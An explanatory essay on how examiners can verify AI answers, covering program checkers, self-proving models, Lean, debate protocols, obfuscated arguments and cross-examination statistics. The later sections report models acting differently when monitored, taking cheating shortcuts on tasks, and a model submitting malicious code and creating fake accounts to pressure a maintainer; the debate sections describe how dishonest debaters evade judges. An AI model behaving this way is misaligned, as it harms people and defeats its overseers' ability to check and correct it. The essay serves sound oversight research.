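An interactive proof requires the examinee to act as the prover, which a program that only outputs answers might not be able to do. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois describe a hypothetical vendor selling a "nano-bio-quantum" computer that tells graphs apart. The customer asks for an interactive proof of each answer, and the vendor replies that he never built the part that gives proofs.

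Blum and Kannan (1989) proposed program checkers in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. As Arora and Barak describe it, a checker takes a program and one of its answers, and may run the same program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker should accept the answer. If the answer is wrong, the checker should be likely to reject it. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject.

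When the question is whether two graphs are the same up to renumbering, the vendor's machine can supply everything the checker needs. If the machine reports that the graphs are different, the checker flips a coin to pick one in secret, scrambles its numbering, and asks the machine which graph it matches. If the machine reports that they are the same, the checker alters the graphs step by step, asking again after each change, until the answers reveal the renumbering.

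Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld applied a related idea to arithmetic, which Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, summarises. Suppose a program is supposed to multiply by 3. The correct function satisfies

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y),

so the tester picks random values of x and y and checks whether the program's outputs satisfy it too. Each round takes three runs of the program, which Moshkovitz (2016), in *Linearity Testing*, notes is the fewest possible for a test of this kind.

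Now suppose that the program multiplies by 2 instead. For inputs of 5 and 8 it returns 10 and 16, which add up to 26, the same value it returns for 13. It will pass every test of this sort, and so would a program that multiplied by 7 or returned 0 for everything. But if the tester knows a single correct value, such as f(1) = 3, running the program on 1 exposes the error. Only functions of the form cx satisfy the rule, and the known value shows that c should be 3. An anchor question is one whose answer the examiner already knows or can check later.

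But a program might be right about 1 and wrong nearly everywhere else. The three researchers therefore tested whether f(z + 1) exceeds f(z) by 3 at random values of z. A program that doubles its input fails this test almost everywhere, even if someone has corrected its answer for 1.

A program that passes may still be wrong on a few inputs, but the tester can often find the right answers for those too. To find f(1000), the tester picks a random number r and adds the program's outputs for r and 1000 − r. The arithmetic wraps around at some huge number, as hours do at 12, so each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any number in the range. If the program is wrong on one input in five, both outputs are right at least 60% of the time. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common total gives the right answer almost every time, even if the program fails on 1000 itself.

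The octahedron example from *LM vs LM* shows the same need for an anchor. The examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, twelve edges and eight faces, which violates Euler's formula. If it had claimed six faces, the numbers would have satisfied the formula, because they would have been those of a cube. To reject that answer, an examiner would have to know at least one fact about octahedra in particular, such as that they have eight faces.

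### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small language models to give an answer and then convince a fixed checking program that it was right. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and a suitable proof is the pair of numbers −1 and 3, because

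(−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6.

The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, so 6 is a common divisor. The equation shows that it is the greatest one, because any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, and therefore divides 6. No wrong answer has a proof that passes this check, so no model can get one accepted.

The researchers compared three ways of training the model to produce proofs. In the first, it learned from examples of accepted proofs. In the second, it also learned from those of its own attempts that the checker accepted. In the third, the examples also included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the two numbers. The table shows how often each model was right and how often it proved its answer.

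| Training | Right | Right and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Examples of proofs, then practice | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The models usually found the answer but often couldn't prove it. Given only examples of proofs, the model failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, though about 97% of those were right. Passing the check here therefore shows that an answer is right, but failing it is little evidence that the answer is wrong. Adding intermediate steps to the examples helped a great deal. The models did more than copy these steps, since they proved more answers than they could have by carrying out only as many steps as the examples showed.

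These models had 6.3 million parameters and did one kind of arithmetic. Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each task, and each task also needs its own sound checker. Their practice method is related to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which developers now widely use to train large models on problems that a program can mark. This training can make a model right more often, but it doesn't give the user a proof of any particular answer.

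Other researchers have tried training the checker as well. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) does this so that the checker doesn't have to be written by hand. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives conditions under which, on most problems, a checker trained on model proofs will accept no faulty reasoning. The guarantee covers any reasoning, even if it is unlike the reasoning in training, but only if the problems come from the same source as the training problems. It therefore doesn't apply when an examiner asks a new kind of question.

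### Proofs that a computer checks

In computer-checked mathematics, the examiner doesn't have to ask questions. The examinee writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. The program would have rejected the fourth step of the faulty proof that o3 wrote in *UQ*, and a reader wouldn't have needed to think of the counterexample.

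Amit and colleagues count models that write formal proofs as a special case of the models they study. Their examples include AlphaGeometry, which can formally prove olympiad-style geometry problems, and models that write proofs in Lean.

Someone who trusts Lean doesn't need to read the proof but still has to read the statement. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement it was given, so a person has to confirm that this statement is the intended claim and not an easier one. That means reading the formal definition of every term in it and checking for extra assumptions.

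The fourth step of o3's proof shows how easily a translation into Lean can go wrong. It falsely assumes that functions that are zero outside some limited region can approximate any bounded continuous function everywhere at once. If someone translated "everywhere at once" as "throughout any limited region you choose", Lean could accept a proof, because that version is true. For example, a function that equals 1 on the chosen region and falls to zero further out approximates the constant function 1 on that region. A reader who didn't notice the change could think Lean had verified the original claim.

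Programmers have the same difficulty when they use formal proofs to check code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls machine-checkable verification one of the few safeguards that can keep up with the amount of code AI now writes. But if a programmer asks only for a proof that a sorting program returns a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and no proof checker will detect that this requirement is missing.

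Alternatively, people can read the proofs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) includes some proofs that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 helped write and that the researchers verified themselves. They describe these proofs as fairly standard, so the gap in knowledge between the researchers and the model was probably small.

### What most questions lack

All of these methods need a claim with an exact meaning and a way to connect it to something the examiner can check alone, such as a coin toss, one value of a formula or a line of a formal proof. A false claim must almost always lead to a false answer at that point.

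The date of the first overland road from Sweden to Finland has no such connection to other answers. An examiner could ask the model about inns, ferries and postal decrees, and might be able to look up some of the answers. But the model can be right about all of those and wrong about the road, since no theorem derives the date of a road from the dates of inns. The examiner also cannot split the question into two random questions about other roads and add the answers, as it could with f(1000).

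Some medical claims do suit the coin game. If a model claims that it can tell the X-rays of two groups of patients apart, an examiner who knows nothing about radiology can pick X-rays at random from either group, hide the labels and ask which group each one came from. A long run of right answers shows that the model can detect a difference. But the difference might be the make of the X-ray machine, and the game doesn't show which patients need treatment. The examiner would need to know what happened to the patients to judge that.

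Many questions also depend on human judgement. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for proofs that a single model could give for such questions, without a second model to argue against it. They treat the human judge as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. The usual interactive proofs don't carry over because they rely on an exact description of the whole computation. An earlier result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules out a method that works for all such problems. If changing any one judgement can change the conclusion, the examiner may have to check them all.

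Chen, Kalai and Xi show that an examiner can rely on spot checks if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the judgements change. Suppose a verdict rests on 1,000 separate judgements and would survive errors in up to 50. To reverse it, a model has to misreport more than 50. If the examiner asks a human about 60 of the 1,000, chosen at random, it has at least a 95% chance of finding a misreported one. The full method also has to confirm that the model asked the right questions, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. The researchers suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority view. Majority voting corrects random slips, but not mistakes that most people share. One of their motivating examples, a long legal contract, isn't robust, because one bad clause can ruin it.

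*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people also make mistakes when they carry out checks. The classical theory assumes an examiner that makes none. If a careless examiner accepts one false claim in a hundred whatever the examinee does, the likelihood ratio of a pass can't exceed 100, even if the coin game alone would give a million.

Policy questions usually meet none of these conditions. For example, before anyone can test the claim that a higher minimum wage will eliminate jobs, someone has to specify the size of the increase, the period, and whether shorter hours count as lost jobs. Even then, the examiner has no secret coin toss whose result it can ask the model to identify. It can compare the model's forecasts with employment figures a few years later if it can work out what those figures would have been without the change.

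## Questioning separate copies of the model

In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, a model with something to hide could reread its story and fit later answers to it. Even without a coin toss, an examiner can prevent this by questioning separate copies, which are instances of the same model that don't see each other's conversations. Police officers question suspects in different rooms for the same reason.

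An examiner can also question the model as it was at an earlier moment. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how this could work, based on their research at OpenAI in late 2019. Whenever the model makes a claim, someone saves a copy of the model in exactly that state. If the meaning of the claim is later disputed, the examiner questions the saved copy, which has no record of what followed and so can't choose the reply that best suits the current state of the argument.

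### A word with two meanings

The researchers wanted to use the method in debate, in which two models argue for different answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Human experts stood in for the models and argued over physics puzzles, one honestly and the other for a wrong answer. The researchers aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

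In free-form debates, the dishonest expert often got away with dodging questions or pretending not to understand them. The researchers therefore made the experts support their answers with a few short claims. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and so on until the dispute was narrow enough for the judge to settle. But arguments were limited to 250 characters, which left little room to define terms, and the dishonest expert could decide later what an earlier phrase had meant.

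In a simple example, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", which makes five. If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, only 7 is left. The argument seems to work only while the meaning of "between" is left open.

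A subtler case came from a physics puzzle in which an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

Suppose the iceberg weighs 90 kilograms. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg displaces 90 litres, perhaps 80 with ice and 10 with the air bubble. When the air escapes and water takes its place, the ice sinks until 90 litres of it are under water. The ice now displaces 10 litres more than before, but the total is still 90 litres, so the water level doesn't change. Whether each of the argument's two steps is true depends on what "the iceberg's displacement" means.

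| Meaning | "The displacement increases" | "If it increases, the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| Ice only | True (80 to 90 litres) | False |
| Ice and air | False (90 litres both times) | True |

Neither meaning makes both steps true. But the dishonest debater can say that the phrase meant the ice if the honest one attacks the first step, and the ice and the air if the honest one attacks the second.

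The honest debater therefore asks the saved copy which meaning it had in mind before choosing which step to attack. If the copy says "ice only", the honest debater attacks the second step, and if it says "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the first. The copy doesn't know which step will be attacked, so it can't choose the meaning that would protect it. If the dishonest debater later switches meanings, the honest one shows the judge what the copy said. The copy might also refuse to choose. Barnes and colleagues hoped that rephrasing the question, and then showing the judge the evasive replies, would solve this, but they thought that any strategy for beating the method would probably involve evasion.

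The iceberg dispute had many ambiguous words. "Weight", for example, could mean mass times gravity or the force on whatever is underneath, which differ slightly because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. If only one word were ambiguous, the honest debater could ask the opponent to define it before attacking anything, but nobody can define every term in advance within the space a judge has time to read. A saved copy of the opponent lets the honest debater ask about a term once it matters and get the answer the opponent would have given at the start.

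### From PSPACE to NEXP

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved that a judge with limited time can use it to settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues claim that questioning saved copies of the model extends this result to NEXP, the class that Babai and colleagues had already reached with two examinees who can't communicate.

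Suppose a calculation has exponentially many steps, and the contents of the computer's memory at any one step are too long for the judge to read. The dishonest debater claims a false result and describes the memory halfway through. If the judge could read a full description, the honest debater could point to the half of the calculation that contains an error, ask for the memory at the midpoint of that half, and repeat this until a single wrong step was left. But the judge can read only a vague description, so the dishonest debater can say it means one state of the memory when defending the first half and a different state when defending the second.

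The honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the start, for any single bit of the calculation, such as the 17th bit of the memory at step one million. The copy doesn't know why the bit is wanted, so its answers amount to a fixed table of the entire calculation. If the table starts correctly and ends with a false result, it must break the computer's rules at some step. The honest debater steers the debate to that step, where the judge has to compare only a few bits. If the dishonest debater then gives a bit that differs from the table, the honest debater asks the saved copy for the same bit several times and shows the judge the conflicting answer.

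### Why the questioner needs to know what the examinee knows

The honest debater in this proof knows where the table goes wrong before asking anything. Barnes and colleagues assume that the two debaters are copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows. The honest debater can predict the saved copy's answer and, if its answers vary, how often it will give each one.

A weaker examiner working alone loses most of this benefit. Someone who knows no physics could ask several saved copies what "displacement" refers to and compare the replies, but they couldn't tell from the argument that this word is the weak point. They might ask about the temperature of the water or the shape of the tub instead, and get the same sensible answer from every copy. Even if they asked the right question and the copy replied "ice only", they would still have to work out that the ice can displace more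 water without the level rising.

An examiner who questions a model alone also loses the opponent's objections. In the debates, the judges were supposed to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so they could treat a statement as true if both debaters accepted it. Without an opponent, nobody in the conversation has both the knowledge and the motive to object to a false statement, so the lack of an objection is very weak evidence that a statement is true.

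Babai and colleagues' examiner needs no expert ally, because it has an exact description of the problem. An examiner with a question about a Swedish road has no such description, but can still ask many separate copies of the model the same follow-up question, such as which towns the road passed through. If the copies name different towns, the model was probably guessing.

They should count all the replies, though. The debate rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer they like. A truthful model that misspoke 5% of the time would slip at least once in ten answers with a probability of

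1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A commenter on the researchers' work raises a similar worry about questions so obscure that two honest copies would answer them differently, such as whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound.

Training models to debate under these rules could also be difficult. A debater does best when its copies all give the same answers and its opponent, which is also a copy, can't predict them. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which a team loses if its members make different moves. They think this game has no equilibrium, so the debaters might never settle on a strategy.

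### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Saved copies prevent a model from shifting its meaning. They don't help against a long argument that has a precise meaning but contains a flaw, if neither the examiner nor the model knows where the flaw is. All the copies will then give the same answers, because they have nothing to adjust. In late 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments, and that they had no remedy. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

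Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test that shows a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none between X and RSA-2048. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But the honest debater can't be sure which one to attack without knowing something about the factors that nobody can calculate in a reasonable time. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range and makes the same claim about each part.

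The dishonest debater can also reply that the honest proof must contain an error somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's is flawed. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since the honest debater could probably convince the judge that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those arguments looked much like honest ones.

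A model can defend any false claim F by choosing a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then arguing that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two steps is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. (In formal logic, a false statement implies anything.) If the model defends both steps in the same way, using new uncertain statements, there are four steps, one of them wrong. After ten rounds, 1,023 of the 1,024 steps are true.

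Suppose an examiner has time to check 20 steps, chosen at random, of an argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw. Even if the examiner judges every step perfectly, the chance of finding the flaw is

20 / 1,000 = 2%.

A sound argument always passes this examination and the flawed one passes 98% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. The examiner would need 950 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw. If it took more than 50 errors to reverse the conclusion, about 60 checks would give the same chance of finding at least one of them.

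Barnes played both the honest and the dishonest debater in an earlier debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet goes further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

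Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can support only conclusions they could verify with that power. The results for PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw. For debaters that can do only a manageable amount of work, they put the limit at the class MA, the problems whose answers have proofs short enough to write out and check with the help of coin tosses. This limit excludes the exponentially long arguments that debate was meant to make accessible. And if the debaters can check every step, they may as well write out the whole argument and let a program trained to imitate a human judge read it.

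This excludes a lot of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write an argument of reasonable length that would let a layperson verify it. A doctor may recognise an illness from having seen hundreds of cases, and any step-by-step argument for the diagnosis might be longer and less reliable than the doctor's judgement.

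### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

One reply is to keep the arguments short enough to write out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) gives protocols in which the honest debater can win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent that does exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge.

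*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol that doesn't require this or need anyone to find the flaw. A prover answers the question and breaks its argument into a few subclaims. An estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and that subclaim becomes the subject of the next round. The prover gains points for the right direction and loses points for the wrong one, in proportion to the size of the error. In the last round, a person settles a claim small enough for them to assess.

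Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 has no factors, and splits the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain it as far as anyone can tell. The estimator knows that a factor exists but not where, so it gives each range a 90% chance of being empty. To profit from this, the prover has to know more than the estimator about some range. If it picks a range at random and declares the 90% too low, it is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 each time, and it is wrong once and loses 0.9. On average it gains

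0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

This protocol also uses questioning without context. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) requires the prover to supply its final pieces of evidence "with no other debate context". Otherwise the prover could change its underlying proof to suit the path the debate had taken.

Their main theorem has two parts. An honest prover can earn a certain minimum reward whatever the estimator does, if its argument meets two conditions. And for any prover that often lies, there is an estimator that keeps its average reward below that level with a limited amount of extra computation, whether or not the conditions hold. (The revision of July 2026 corrects an error in an earlier version of the theorem.)

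The first condition is that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly. The second is stability, which means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. For example, suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, this happens at most 20% of the time, however the errors are related, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead needed all twelve subclaims to be true, it could be wrong up to 60% of the time, and ρ would be 12.

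The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for ρ = 4 and about 250,000 for ρ = 12. Debate is therefore almost no better than checking steps at random when an argument needs all its steps. The prover must also use few subclaims per round, because each additional one multiplies the theorem's bound on the estimator's work by about eight.

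In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes called the technical work impressive but said it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was telling obfuscated arguments, which are false, from true arguments that look the same. The new protocol avoids accepting the false ones by rejecting unstable arguments in general, including true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this loss and suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the new protocol for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

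In another exchange in the comments, a reader asked what stops the prover from hiding a flaw from the estimator. Irving replied that the estimator has to know what the prover knows, for instance because the two are similar models and one can see the other's reasoning. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, he expected it to find arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against. So the protocol relies on the same assumption as the saved copies did in 2019. A developer can satisfy this assumption by using two copies of the strong model, but a person or a weaker model can't take the estimator's place.

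The theorem covers average rewards over many questions, so it doesn't certify any particular answer. It shows that if training reaches the right equilibrium, it gives the prover an incentive to be right on most questions. The theorem also proves that a good estimator exists, but the proof constructs it using the correct answers, so it doesn't give a practical way to find one.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to find one by training Llama models with one to eight billion parameters to debate questions about long reading passages, with larger models judging the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% for the smallest model, and in a sample debate from a larger one its probabilities were close to 50%, even though it had access to the passage. Training hardly changed the prover, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.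 Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation. Their debates were shallow, and they didn't measure obfuscation. Results from models this small are also weak evidence about what current models could learn.

### What the copies have in common

Copies of a model have all learned exactly the same things, unlike suspects in separate rooms, who have different memories. A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats whenever it is asked. If the model gives the same wrong date however the question is phrased, every copy will probably give that date too, so their agreement isn't evidence that the date is right. Questioning the copies separately can't expose such an error, because they can agree without hearing each other's answers.

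Copies can also tell the same lie, so separating them works best when the model has to improvise. A saved copy keeps any plan the model had made before it was saved, so if the model worked out its story before making the claim, the copy will know the story too. Starting a new conversation removes the plan, but the same model may well invent the same details again. Babai and colleagues' method can catch a prearranged story, but only for exactly described problems, where any false story must break a rule somewhere.

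Finally, a copy may recognise that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. They can also do more thinking without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Models AISI had tested before could manage only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. An examiner who reads a model's written reasoning may therefore find no sign that it has prepared a story or noticed the test.

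Other evidence suggests that this awareness affects what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of audit transcripts, internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test were connected to a concrete choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%.

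A model's answers under questioning can also differ from its actions during a task. In an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though AISI (2026) found that no harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An examiner who had only the model's answers would not have found this conflict.

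A saved copy that recognises it is being examined still lacks information. For example, if it suddenly gets a question about the word "displacement", it may well guess that someone is cross-examining it, but it doesn't know which step of the argument the examiner is challenging. It can stay vague or give an answer that the model prepared when it first made the claim.

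## What a contradiction shows and what a pass shows

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but the claim under test may still be true. In one of the examinations that Cohen and colleagues ran, GPT-3 correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. The examiner, also GPT-3, asked which club he joined in 2003, and the examinee answered Sporting CP, the club he left that year. When the examiner asked for proof, the examinee mentioned official documents confirming the transfer to Sporting CP. There was no such transfer, but the examiner accepted this answer and ruled the original claim false.

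The examiner was right that the two answers conflicted, but it had no good reason to prefer the later one. The researchers read 96 examinations by hand and found that in about 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a true claim, the examinee had given a false answer during questioning.

After finding a contradiction, an examiner can ask questions whose answers depend on which statement is true, such as where Ronaldo played in 2002 and which club received the transfer fee. If the model answers that he played for Sporting and that Manchester United paid Sporting the fee, its first statement fits these answers and its second doesn't. This shows only which statement is inconsistent with the model's other answers. That statement may still be the true one if the model has learned a whole false history of the subject.

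### False alarms

Some contradictions come from random variation. Models usually pick their words partly by chance, so a model may give two different answers to the same question even if nothing in between prompted the change. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separate this variation from the effect of questioning. They take a question and a model's answer, add a line in which the user challenges the answer, and ask again. Then they replay the same conversation without the challenge. The difference in how often the answer changes is the effect of the challenge. In some of the arithmetic tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers without being challenged.

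An examiner can run the same control and also ask the original question 20 times in separate conversations before starting. On moral questions, a mild challenge changed a model's verdict almost 40 percentage points more often when its own answers had been split than when all 21 had agreed. If the answers vary, the model was probably guessing, but that is a reason to doubt all of them, including the original claim.

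Questioning can also push a model into abandoning a true answer. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions, kept the ones each model got right, and then showed it an argument for a wrong option. The models switched to a wrong answer between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. In every one of these contradictions, the first answer was the true one. GPT-5.1's rate rose to 30.4% when the prompt stated that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session, so quoting a model's own words back at it may make things worse. (The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and some of the models were small.)

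Pushing back can also correct mistakes, but it did more harm than good in the two models that *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes. They switched to a wrong answer about 42% of the time when they were right, and to the right answer only about 13% of the time when they were wrong. If such a model starts with 60 right answers out of 100, pushing back on all 100 will spoil about 25 right answers and correct about five wrong ones. Pushing back does more harm than good unless fewer than about a quarter of the model's original answers were right.

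No single wording of a challenge is safe for every model. Huang and Zhang found that when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its moral verdicts 38 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another, the increase was only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts in either case. An examiner can reduce the pressure by not revealing which answer it doubts, and can put the same question to a separate copy of the model that hasn't heard the challenge. If only the challenged copy changes its answer, the change is poor evidence against the claim.

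Ambiguous wording causes other false alarms. In another of Cohen and colleagues' examinations, ChatGPT claimed that Ben Findon wrote the song "I'm in the Mood for Dancing". When questioned, it listed three writers, including Findon, and the examiner rejected the claim because he was only one of them, although the researchers had counted it as correct. In a different examination, ChatGPT claimed that the producer of the film *Precious* was Lee Daniels, then listed six producers, including Daniels, and the examiner accepted the claim. An examiner can prevent this by deciding before the questioning whether "the producer" means the only producer.

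Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem, because a model may be biased towards one of the two words. Huang and Zhang asked both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model should answer yes to exactly one of these, but pressure shifted the models towards "no" on both questions. A model that answers no to both has contradicted itself, but the cause may be a bias towards the word "no" rather than confusion about the action. Asking for the verdict in a full sentence avoids this problem.

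Sometimes two answers seem to conflict only because a fact is missing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, one source says that Tweety is a bird and another says that Tweety can't fly. These reports seem to conflict until a third source says that Tweety is a penguin. A model under examination can give the same explanation even if it's false, so the examiner should ask a separate copy of the model what kind of bird Tweety is, without mentioning flying.

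Finally, the examiner may be at fault. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work and had a model look for them. When the reviewing model could ask the author questions and review again, it found slightly more errors but raised 62% more false alarms. The share of its objections that were right fell from 30% to 20%. Song attributes this partly to reviewers inventing faults after they ran out of real ones, and partly to their criticising the conversation instead of the work.

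Someone can test whether an examiner wrongly rejects claims by giving it claims already known to be true and counting how many it rejects. They can also require the examiner to quote the conflicting answers and state the rule those answers break, then show only the quotes and the rule to a second examiner. In Cohen and colleagues' 2023 study, 9% to 15% of examinations ended in a rejection only because the examiner gave no clear verdict, so some claims were rejected without any contradiction.

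### The likelihood ratio of a pass

The value of a pass depends on the likelihood ratio, L, which is the chance that a true claim passes divided by the chance that a false one does. If an examiner rejects nine in ten false claims but also nine in ten true ones, L is 1, and a pass is no evidence that a claim is true.

To use the ratio, one needs the odds that the claim was true before the examination. Bayes' theorem then gives

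odds after a pass = odds before × L.

Suppose half of a model's claims on some subject are true, so the odds that any one of them is true are 1 to 1. If L is 4, a pass raises those odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If only one claim in 20 is true, the odds start at 1 to 19 and the same pass raises them to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. A reader therefore can't work out how likely a claim is to be true from the examiner's report that it passed without an estimate of how often such claims are true.

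### The results from 2023

Cohen and colleagues published the figures needed to calculate L, though for models that are now very old. They took 1,000 questions from each of four sets: LAMA and PopQA, which ask for single facts; TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions; and Natural Questions, which contains questions from real users. A model answered each question in the form of a claim, and the researchers compared the examiner's verdict with the known answer. In the version that worked best, they ran each examination three times and rejected the claim if at least two verdicts went against it.

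They report precision, the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. With voting, precision was between 79% and 88% and recall between 71% and 84%, depending on the models and the questions.

When ChatGPT examined its own claims on PopQA, 45.6% of the claims were correct, precision was 87.0% and recall was 84.0%. Out of 1,000 claims, that makes 456 true and 544 false. A recall of 84% means that the examiner rejected 457 of the false claims and passed 87. A precision of 87% means that those 457 were 87% of all the rejections, so there were about 525 rejections, and 68 of them were of true claims. The other 388 true claims passed. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore

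L = (388 / 456) / (87 / 544) = 0.85 / 0.16 ≈ 5.3.

Of the 475 claims that passed, 388 were true, so a pass raised the chance that a claim was true from 46% to about 82%. A rejection lowered it to 13%.

Simply asking the model whether it was sure did much worse. ChatGPT stood by 88% of its true claims but also by 64% of its false ones, a ratio of about 1.4. If it stood by a claim, the chance that the claim was true rose from 46% to only 54%.

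The same calculation for the other pairings on PopQA gives lower ratios.

| Examiner | Examinee | True before | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | L | True after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 46% | 85% | 16% | 5.3 | 82% |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 44% | 80% | 29% | 2.8 | 69% |
| ChatGPT | LLaMA-7B | 25% | 69% | 23% | 3.1 | 50% |

After a pass, a claim by LLaMA-7B was still as likely to be false as true, mostly because so few of its claims were true in the first place. With ChatGPT on LAMA, true claims were only about four times as likely to pass as false ones, but 94.5% of the claims that passed were true because 81% of all its claims were. A high share of true claims among those that pass can therefore reflect easy questions more than a good examination.

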